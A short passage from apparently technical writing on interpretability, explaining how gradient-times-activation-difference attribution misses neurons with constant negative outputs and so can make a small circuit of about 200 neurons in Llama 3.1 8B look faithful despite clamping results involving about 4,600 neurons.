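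Attribution can also overlook negative values, depending on the baseline. With paired prompts, the score multiplies a gradient by the difference between a neuron's two activations. A neuron that outputs −0.2 on both prompts therefore scores zero, however much the model relies on that output. If the neuron is left out of the circuit but held at its average, its contribution remains, so the circuit still passes the faithfulness test. The clamp that Kong and colleagues used removes this kind of contribution. So about 200 neurons could account for agreement even though clamping about 4,600 ruins a grammar test. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody seems to have checked how much the two sets of neurons overlap.
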